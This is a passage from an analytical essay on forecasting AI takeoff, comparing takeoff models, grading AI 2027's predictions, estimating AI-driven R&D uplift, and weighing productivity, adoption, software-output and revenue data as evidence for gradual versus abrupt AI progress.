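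Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, comes to a similar conclusion from the other direction. She advises people who expect a sudden change to stop saying "AGI" and name the milestone they think will trigger it, such as fully automated AI research. Naming the milestone also makes clear what to measure. For automated research, that is how much of the work still needs people and how long each new generation of AI takes to build. Outsiders currently depend on the companies for both numbers.

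## Finding when takeoff models start to disagree

A takeoff model is a set of equations for how fast AI capability and output grow once AI does much of the research or work. Forecasters mostly use these models to predict the date of milestones such as fully automated AI research. They can also use them to estimate when evidence will start to distinguish gradual from abrupt takeoff. To do this, they run a model once with settings that lead to an explosion and once with settings that don't, then find the first date at which the two runs give clearly different values for a measurable quantity.

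The models may start to disagree well before strong AGI. In 2026 the blog Second Thoughts said that the predictions of the two views "do not diverge" until strong AGI arrives. Lifland replied that, taken literally, this meant there would be no evidence either way until then, and the blogger added "much" to the claim.

### From training compute to coding speed

Tom Davidson built an influential early model of this kind in 2023 at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder. It starts from effective compute, the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms all raise effective compute. As it rises, AI can do more of the economy's mental work, including research on chips and algorithms, which raises effective compute further. The model's main output is the time between AI that can do 20% of mental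 tasks and AI that can do all of them, and Davidson's median was about three years. The result depends most on the gap in effective compute between those two points, which nobody had a good way to measure.

A different input, the rate of algorithmic progress, turned out to be badly wrong. Under a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a reader quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Alexander found that Davidson, and Ajeya Cotra in an earlier forecast, had come close on spending and chip prices but had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over three years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by 2.2 and 200% growth by 27, so this error alone made forecasts of effective compute about 12 times too low.

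Epoch AI's GATE, published in 2025, links compute to automation in a similar way and adds investors who decide how much to spend on chips and other capital by weighing consumption now against the output they expect from automation. Its outputs include GDP, investment and the share of tasks automated. The results depend heavily on how much effective compute full automation requires, how easily AI's work can replace people's, and how much friction slows the movement of capital and workers. Because investors in the model anticipate the gains from automation, spending on chips can rise long before GDP does.

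The AI Futures Project's model focuses on AI companies. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Earlier versions used METR's time horizon to work out how capable that AI must be, and one assumption about the trend could move the forecast date by decades. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, which extrapolate revenue and coding uplift, the speed-up that software engineers at AI companies get from AI.

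They give coding uplift the most weight, and the simplest extrapolation from it needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for the part of uplift above 1, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months.

| Inputs | Arrival of the automated coder |
|---|---|
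| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months (from Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 today (the top of the range in METR's developer study) | May 2029 |

The starting value matters more here than how the milestone is defined. That is an advantage over the time horizon, but the starting value is the number people know least about.

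Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, and took this as some reason for confidence. But he chose the inputs to all three himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be.

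### One model, two runs

To find a divergence date, an analyst writes down everything the two runs share, changes one setting, and runs both forward. For each observable, the analyst decides in advance how big a gap would stand out from the error. The divergence date is when the gap first exceeds that size.

The example here is a toy, though several of its numbers come from the August update. It tracks the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the forecasters put at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Assume that AI already makes progress 1.2 times as fast as people would manage alone, so that without AI the index would rise by 12.5 points a year. In *AI 2027*, better algorithms account for half of all progress, so a pace of 1.2 means an R&D uplift, U, of 1.4. With x for the points gained since August 2026, the model is:

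points gained per year = 12.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × U)

U = 1 + 0.4 × 2^(x ÷ 7.5)

The part of U above 1 doubles every 7.5 points, or every six months at the August pace. This is slightly slower than Kokotajlo's five months for coding, because coding is only part of research.

The fast run has no limit on U. In the slow run, U stops at 2, as it would if half of the research work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, could never go faster.

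| Months after August 2026 | U, slow run | U, fast run | Index, slow run | Index, fast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 161 | 161 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 169 | 169 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 178 | 180 |
| 15 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 183 | 188 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 34 | 188 | 209 |

The runs are identical until U reaches 2 in March 2027, so every observation before then has a likelihood ratio of 1. The fast run goes to infinity in March 2028, 18.6 months after it starts. In reality, some limit would stop the growth before then, but the months between the split and that limit are still informative.

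The next table uses two published rules of thumb to convert the index into other observables. Naam reports that five index points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, and in the August update, revenue grows tenfold for every 15 points. The GDP row is based on a guess that 15 points add 1% to output after a year's delay.

| Observable | Smallest gap that counts | Runs separate |
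|---|---|---|
| R&D uplift, measured with inside access | Factor of 1.5 | July 2027 |
| R&D uplift, from staff surveys | Factor of 3 | November 2027 |
| Revenue of AI companies | Factor of 2 | November 2027 |
| Time horizon | Factor of 2 | November 2027 |
| GDP | 1% of output | January 2029 |

Good measurements of uplift give about seven months' warning before the fast run explodes, while the time horizon and revenue give less than four. GDP gives no warning, because it separates the runs ten months after the explosion. Even if 15 points added 5% to output instead of 1%, the GDP figures would not diverge until October 2028.

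The runs diverge first in uplift because it drives everything else. The index adds up past progress, so it responds later. After a year, the fast run's uplift is 1.6 times the slow run's, but their index values differ by only about a point.

Uplift is also the hardest quantity to measure. The factor of 1.5 roughly matches METR's uncertainty about a related quantity, the overall speed-up at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Surveys are even less reliable. For coding alone, the August update cites figures from 1.04 in METR's study to 4 in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With errors that large, uplift has no advantage over a publicly available time horizon.

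Revenue has the opposite problem. If accounting error, perhaps 20%, were the only uncertainty, revenue would separate the runs by August 2027. But nobody knows how much revenue a given gain in capability should bring. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, while the historical rule implies tenfold. If a company earned 50% more than the slow run predicted, the cause could be good salespeople rather than faster gains in capability.

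The table also assumes that observers know today's pace. Suppose AI speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.1, so U starts at 1.2, and there is no ceiling. After a year this run has an uplift of 1.94 and an index of 178, almost the same as the slow run that started at 1.2 and hit its ceiling. Yet it explodes in July 2028. An observer unsure of the starting pace would have to wait until December 2027, instead of July, for the uplift to be clearly above the ceiling.

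A higher ceiling shortens the warning time too. If U stops at 4 instead of 2, the runs stay identical for 13 months, and at most five months remain before the fast run explodes. A real ceiling would probably take effect gradually, so the runs would diverge a little earlier, but those early differences would be too small to notice.

### Six years, many decades, or no verdict

Published calibrations disagree much more than these two runs do. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one raises productivity in the others and higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches a singularity within six years.

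That is compatible with the column Davidson and colleagues wrote about the paper, which allows that an economy just past the explosion threshold could take many decades to explode. The delay depends on how far past the threshold the economy is, so "explosive" does not by itself mean "soon". In the feedback equation from the previous section, with a first doubling of one year, the singularity is six years away at a feedback strength of 1.26 and 73 years away at 1.02.

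The elasticity of substitution is again the assumption that matters most. The six-year simulation leaves out bottlenecks, and the column's 13% threshold for explosive growth also relies on the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which more of one input can always compensate for too little of another. Suppose AI does tasks that account for 13% of costs, and the number of AI workers rises a thousandfold. Output then rises by a factor of 2.5 under Cobb-Douglas, but by only 15% with an elasticity of 0.5.

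Davidson and colleagues consider bottlenecks important to the economics of AI, though they argue that AI can keep taking over new tasks fast enough to offset the drag. That may be right, but it shifts the question from the share of tasks AI does today to how quickly that share grows, and there is much less data on its growth.

The effect of automation also depends on where it happens. Diminishing returns have historically been much weaker in hardware research than elsewhere, so automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out automated hardware research, so Lifland and Halstead both adjust their own forecasts to a faster takeoff than the model's output.

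*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, examines the same loop. In a note for METR, two of them explain that they avoided "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people define it so differently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth or for full autonomy. The paper focuses on whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Shortages of data, computing power or experiments could stop an acceleration, but the two find that the evidence for each of these is not overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

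The most uncertain link is reportedly how much a gain in capability speeds up the improvement of algorithms. In the toy model, a gain of 7.5 points doubles the part of uplift above 1. If doubling it takes 15 points instead, the fast run explodes after 37 months rather than 19. Nobody can currently rule out either value, so a single date forecast from such a model is mostly a guess about this link.

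### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* can be tested because it made numerical predictions. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, graded them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), comparing the scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. A score of 1 meant that a quantity had moved as fast as the scenario predicted. Overall, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace.

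The headline figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged within categories first and got 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual grades vary a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%, which is less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

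The time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical simulated run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace when measured against the mistaken graph that had circulated with the scenario. Both figures are for METR's benchmark tasks. Naam calculates that on real research tasks, the AI in use at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, and the AI at Google only up to about nine. He estimates that the scenario overstated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100.

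By August 2026 the forecasters had raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Dividing the scenario's 23 months to a superhuman coder by 0.75 moves its arrival from March 2027 to about November 2027. The August update puts the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, in mid-2027.

Other forecasters did worse, mostly by underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it most. AI researchers and Todd also underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic.

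A good grade alone doesn't favour the abrupt view, because someone who holds the gradual view could have extended the same trends through 2025 and 2026. The graders guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

### The uplift grade of 17%

R&D uplift should be the exception, because it drives the acceleration in the scenario. The text of the grading describes uplift only as behind pace. Second Thoughts reported that it was "only 17%" of the scenario's prediction. In the comments, Kokotajlo and Lifland objected to this reading but did not dispute the number.

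Lifland wrote that the figure describes the pace of progress, and that progress was "17% slower" than predicted. This is probably a slip, because progress that was 17% slower would earn a grade of 83%, and the August update describes the uplift grade as much lower than the others. Kokotajlo explained that the low figure came from an error in the starting point. The forecasters now believe their April 2025 estimate of uplift was too high. By the end of 2025, uplift had only reached roughly that level.

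An invented example shows how this can produce such a low grade. Suppose forecasters estimate uplift at 1.20 one year and expect 1.50 the next, a gain of 0.30. They later decide that the starting value was actually 1.05 and that uplift has reached 1.25. Uplift has then gained 0.05 from the original starting value, or 17% of the forecast gain, but 0.20 from the corrected one, or 67%.

The AI Futures Project had a good reason for the correction. It told a reader that it had published the scenario before the release of METR's trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which developers took longer with AI than without it. But a forecaster who extrapolates the doubling time will now predict faster growth than before, because past uplift turned out to be lower than expected. In the invented example, the part of uplift above 1 was supposed to grow 2.5-fold, from 0.20 to 0.50. After the correction, it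 has grown fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25.

Lower uplift than the model predicts may only delay the explosion, or it may count against the model, depending on whether the level of uplift is too low or its growth with capability is too slow. In the toy model, halving the part of uplift above 1 in August 2026 delays the explosion by about four months. If uplift grew half as fast for each point of capability, the delay would be about a year and a half, and if it stopped growing altogether, there would be no explosion. The 17% is mostly an error in the level, so it is weak evidence against the abrupt view.

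It does cast doubt on the forecasters' ability to measure the quantity their model depends on. They could also explain away the next shortfall by correcting the starting point again. To prevent that, they would have to commit in advance to a growth rate, for instance that the part above 1 will at least double for every ten index points, and name the study that will measure it.

### Ahead of the scenario in November

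The lag had reversed by 10 November 2026, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reported that AI was accelerating progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That factor was based on METR's report on Anthropic, in which the evaluators guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Their estimate of a five-month lead seems high. If algorithms supply half of progress, an overall pace of 1.7 implies an R&D uplift of 2.4. The scenario puts uplift at 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so by this arithmetic the lead is two or three months. Either way, uplift had gone from the scenario's worst-graded prediction to ahead of schedule in nine months.

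This was unlikely under the forecasters' own model. In August, even the most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. The forecasters now all think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

They reached this partly by discarding every simulated run that did not match the new figure. The remaining runs have a median date of February 2027. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May makes the forecast slower, because growth since then is less steep. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of reaching the same milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and notes that small changes in acceleration can shift the date dramatically.

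Discarding runs in this way assumes the measurement is correct, but false alarms can weaken it as evidence. Suppose an acceleration of 1.7 had a 4% chance under a fast version of the model and a 1% chance under a slow one, a ratio of 4. If METR's method would give such a reading 10% of the time even when the true acceleration was lower, the ratio drops to 1.25.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate of the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's older scores understated its models, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in training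 compute had not caused it.

Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The result's implications for the toy model depend on which estimate is used. In both of the model's runs, AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.3 in November 2026. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, the factor is 1.8, which is above the slow run's maximum of 1.5 and would rule out a ceiling of 2 on uplift. If AI is responsible for 80% of the 1.4 estimate from all developers' models, the factor is 1.3, which matches both runs.

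## Weighing productivity, adoption and revenue figures

People outside the AI companies cannot measure R&D uplift, so they mostly argue from economic statistics such as productivity growth, the share of firms that use AI, the amount of software that programmers ship, and AI companies' revenue. In the toy model, GDP separated the slow run from the fast one only after the explosion, and revenue separated them a few months before it.

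To score such a figure, an analyst has to ask what each camp expected before it was published. The joint statement of November 2025 is a useful starting point because both camps expected AI to spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrives. The probabilities in this section are rough judgments based on that forecast, and readers who disagree can substitute their own.

### What a productivity figure can show

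Economists often estimate AI's effect on output by multiplying a few numbers. Suppose 22% of firms use AI, close to the US Census Bureau's estimate for mid-2026. Suppose they use it for 5% of their tasks and it saves 30% of the time on those tasks. The economy then saves 0.22 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.33% of its working time. Labour accounts for about 60% of costs, so output per worker rises by 0.6 × 0.33%, or about 0.2%. If firms later add machines and buildings to match, the gain grows to about 0.33%.

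This one-off rise in the level of output, spread over two years, adds a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth. The annualized quarterly growth rate of US output per hour commonly moves by a percentage point or more from one quarter to the next, and statisticians revise the figures for years, so nobody could see AI's contribution in that series.

Large firms use AI more than small ones, so weighting firms by number of employees raises the measured adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, put the rate at 18% of firms around the end of 2025, but at 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees.

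| Share of employment at firms using AI | Share of their tasks | Gain in output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 32% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 32% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 20% | 1.8% |

Narayanan's World Bank slides, which draw on his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contain a similar calculation. About 40% of American adults use generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, and he estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that AI saves a quarter of the time on the work it is used for.

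Every row of the table is compatible with both views for the next year or two. Suppose AI is expected to add 0.2 points to next year's growth under the gradual view and 0.3 under the abrupt view, while everything else moves measured growth by about half a point in a typical year. One year's figure would then provide, on average, about 0.03 bits of information about which view is right. If growth came in 1.2 points above its old trend, enough to make headlines, the likelihood ratio in favor of the abrupt view would be about 1.5, which would raise a 25% belief in that view to 33%. If growth came in 0.3 points below trend, the ratio would be 0.8.

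### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures can also come before a large effect. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) observe that general-purpose technologies like AI need a great deal of supporting investment. Firms have to retrain people, reorganise work and put their data in order. National accounts measure this spending poorly because most of it produces nothing tangible or sellable.

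An invented firm has 100 workers who make 100 units. It sets five of them to rebuild its processes around AI, and output falls to 95. Measured productivity drops by 5%, although the firm is also making an asset that the statistics leave out. A few years later the five go back to their old jobs and the new processes raise output to 115, which puts measured productivity 21% above its low point. The whole rise appears in the statistics as greater efficiency because they omit the investment that produced part of it. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping before it climbs.

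Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected the US figures for hidden investment in computer hardware and software, and found that total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) was 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017. If that gap took thirty years to open, it grew by about half a percentage point a year, which is several times the yearly effect of AI in the calculation above.

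The J-curve makes weak early figures likely whether AI eventually raises output by a little or a lot. The dip could last twenty years, which would suit the gradual view, or two, which would suit the abrupt one, so a flat statistic in 2026 has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A later surge would also be easy to misread, because official figures overstate productivity growth while firms collect the returns on uncounted investment. Part of the surge could therefore come from work done years earlier.

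The argument applies only where firms are making the hidden investment. In the Census working paper, 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Most American firms had barely started reorganising, so the low figures probably reflect light use more than a hidden dip.

### One survey, two questions

In the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) considers the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI. The Bureau samples 1.2 million firms and surveys 200,000 of them every two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked whether a firm had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write its advertisements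 could have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one.

| Period | Question | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Any business function | 17% to 20% |
| Late September 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |

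The first three figures come from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organisation. The winter and spring range comes from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the latest figure comes from a chart of the Bureau's data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Joining the two series makes adoption appear to rise by 73% in two months. No single multiplier can correct for the new wording, because it raised the figure by 47% for professional services and by 159% for manufacturing, according to Allen.

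Even within each series, adoption can seem to speed up or slow down, depending on whether growth is measured in percentage points or as a percentage. Adoption rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025. Since November 2025 it has risen at a yearly rate of about 8 points, or 49%. Growth has become faster in points but slower in percentages, as one would expect on the lower half of an S-curve. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve through the first and last values of the new series reaches 50% of firms around the end of 2028 and 90% around 2033.

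Short stretches of the series have misled people before. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the old series that appeared to show large companies using AI less. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart with the data released on 22 October 2026. Firms with at least 250 employees had reached 40.7% on the new question. The apparent decline was noise and would have been a poor reason to move towards either view.

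The rise to 24.6% was not very surprising, because at the turn of the year firms had told the Bureau they expected about 22% of them to be using AI within six months. If a rise of this size had a 60% probability under the abrupt view and 55% under the gradual view, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, which would raise a 25% belief in the abrupt view to 27%.

### Breadth, depth and intensity

Narayanan and Kapoor called the argument over the speed of diffusion "surreal" because the two camps disagree about the present as well as the future. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that each side was growing more certain as more evidence appeared. This can happen when the two sides watch different measures of adoption, such as breadth (how many firms or people use AI at all), depth (how many of their tasks or functions they use it for) and intensity (how much they use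 it in those tasks or functions).

Around the end of 2025, three respectable American surveys gave very different answers.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, each firm counting equally | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Workers who used it every day in the previous week | 12% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI, according to its executives | 78% |

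Allen thinks most of the gap comes from whether the figures count firms or workers. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but provide only 27% of the jobs, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% and provide 56%. One large bank therefore adds a single firm to the first row and tens of thousands of workers to the last. Executives may also feel pressure to report that they use AI, which would raise the 78% figure. In that executive survey, 35% of respondents said they used AI for up to an hour a week.

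Broader measures give higher figures. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. The figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are probably keener on new software than most businesses. A Goldman Sachs survey described in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) found that 86% of small businesses used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. All the firms surveyed had been through Goldman's business training programme.

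People who think diffusion is fast cite adoption figures like 78% and 86%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion", since giving people access to a tool doesn't change how they work. For nearly a year after OpenAI released its reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. In surveys, most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then apparently took another year to reach 200 million.

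Part of the evidence on depth and intensity of use can also support the abrupt view. Narayanan and Kapoor report that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. People had stayed away partly because they had to pick the model from a menu, and the company removed that obstacle in a day. Some obstacles to diffusion can be removed that quickly, while others, such as hospital liability rules, cannot. The surveys don't show which kind is more common.

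AI's effect on productivity depends on the share of firms using it, the share of tasks they use it for and the time it saves on those tasks, so a large increase in one of these may raise productivity very little. Suppose the share of firms using AI doubles from 22% to 44%, but the new adopters use it for only 1% of their tasks. The gain in output per worker then rises from 0.20% to 0.24%.

McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies found the same contrast. Large companies were using AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, more widely than a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit had hardly moved. People with the gradual view would expect agents to spread well before they paid off, and people with the abrupt view would expect much the same from companies that have no part in AI research. Profit is also a poor measure of usefulness, because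 competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. It seems fair to give this result a probability of 70% under the gradual view and 60% under the abrupt one, an abrupt-to-gradual ratio of about 0.86.

### More code, and less of it shipped

AI has gone furthest in software, where two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much it has achieved. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output within a year with the help of AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are packaged changes to a program that colleagues normally check before adding them. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

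The raw doubling includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, AI accounted for a 1.46-fold rise. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

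The extra pull requests do not look like padding. The median one grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't show what the added code was worth. They also consider the company closer to an upper bound than an average, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

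Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of the work in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with records of when each one started using AI. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

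| Measure of output | Multiple after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The studies roughly agree on pull requests, the one stage they both measure. He and colleagues measured no later stages, and in Demirer and colleagues' GitHub data most of the remaining gain disappears after pull requests. If the company's gains shrank in the same proportion as those of developers on GitHub, its doubling of pull requests would produce about 23% more releases, and a 1.46-fold increase, the cautious estimate, would produce about 11% more. These figures are only a guess, since the GitHub data leave out software that companies write for internal use.

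Users took up even less of the extra software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025 on most of four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the additional apps were poor or people take time to find new ones.

Narayanan has an explanation for these shrinking gains. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he divided software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for it. Each takes about a third of the effort, and AI has sped up only the coding. If writing code took no time, the whole job would go 1.5 times as fast. Mounk objected that this may describe only the current stage of the technology, and that new companies built around AI could automate more of the deciding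 and checking. The GitHub data can't rule that out, because agents that work alone already do some of the steps that follow coding.

A doubling of pull requests might have had a probability of 50% under the abrupt view and 40% under the gradual one, while a rise of only 30% in releases might have had probabilities of 50% and 60%. The ratios, 1.25 and 0.83, nearly cancel when multiplied. The two results are also not independent, because both depend on the quality of the same few tools.

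Another estimate by Demirer and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the abrupt view. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it at 0.25, lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. In the weak-link formula, machines that become infinitely good at tasks making up half of all costs would then raise output by only 26%. An R&D uplift of 5, which Kokotajlo and Lifland assigned to the superhuman coder, would require AI to take over tasks making up more than 99% of research costs. However, the estimate comes from app publishing rather than AI research, and an AI company can reorganise its own laboratory much faster than the software industry can reorganise itself.

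### Revenue

Revenue has an advantage over surveys because customers have to pay. Companies usually report it as an annual rate, multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve. In September 2026 *Axios* reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual rate was near $70 billion, up from about $20 billion at the end of 2025. In August Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's rate had topped $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are right, the two companies' combined rate was about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output.

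The next table extends that sum at several rates of growth and compares it with world output of about $120 trillion.

| Growth per year | After one year | After two years | After three years | Share of world output after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $270 billion | $540 billion | $1.1 trillion | 0.9% |
| 3× | $405 billion | $1.2 trillion | $3.6 trillion | 3% |
| 5× | $675 billion | $3.4 trillion | $17 trillion | 14% |
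| 10× | $1.4 trillion | $13.5 trillion | $135 trillion | More than all of it |

Revenue that doubles every year until 2029 is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI companies to succeed by building products and helping customers use them, so strong sales fit their view. Revenue that triples every year for three years would strain the gradual view. Customers would be paying 3% of world output for AI by late 2029, fifteen times the gain in the productivity calculation, and they wouldn't keep paying without expecting at least that much in return. Fivefold annual growth would reach about the same level in two years. Tenfold annual growth for three years is impossible unless the economy itself grows explosively, so the recent rule of thumb, a tenfold rise for every 15 index points, can't hold for very long.

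One year of moderate growth does little to separate the gradual view from the abrupt one. The probabilities here are invented, and they allow for versions of the abrupt view in which sales grow more slowly than the fivefold to sevenfold increase that the AI Futures Project forecasts.

| Growth in the two companies' revenue over the next year | Abrupt view | Gradual view | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
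| Less than 2× | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |
| 2× to 3× | 25% | 40% | 0.63 |
| 3× to 5× | 40% | 25% | 1.6 |
| More than 5× | 25% | 5% | 5 |

With these numbers, the expected information is about half a bit, far more than a year of productivity data provides. That figure would be lower if forecasters were less sure how much revenue a given gain in capability brings.

Growth in AI companies' revenue also overstates the growth in their customers' output. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. If many firms are at this stage, AI companies can report rapid revenue growth while their customers' output rises only modestly, and that revenue growth could stop once customers decide what the tools are worth.

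### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Before the current boom, the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for economic signs that could distinguish gradual from abrupt AI futures. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he set out a growth model in which computers can eventually drive ever-faster growth, and worked out what the data should look like if the economy were on that path. He wanted economists to be able to rerun the tests as new data came in.

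The economist Robin Hanson describes the model in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias. In the model, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (such as computers and software) is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital gradually takes a larger share of the work.

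A simplified version, with no new investment and with improvements that reach all capital, shows how much depends on that elasticity. If capital starts with a third of all income, output grows by about 3.3% a year at first. With an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share reaches half after about 36 years, and output then grows by 5% a year. With an elasticity of 0.25, the same improvements shrink capital's share, and growth falls below 0.3% a year within a decade.

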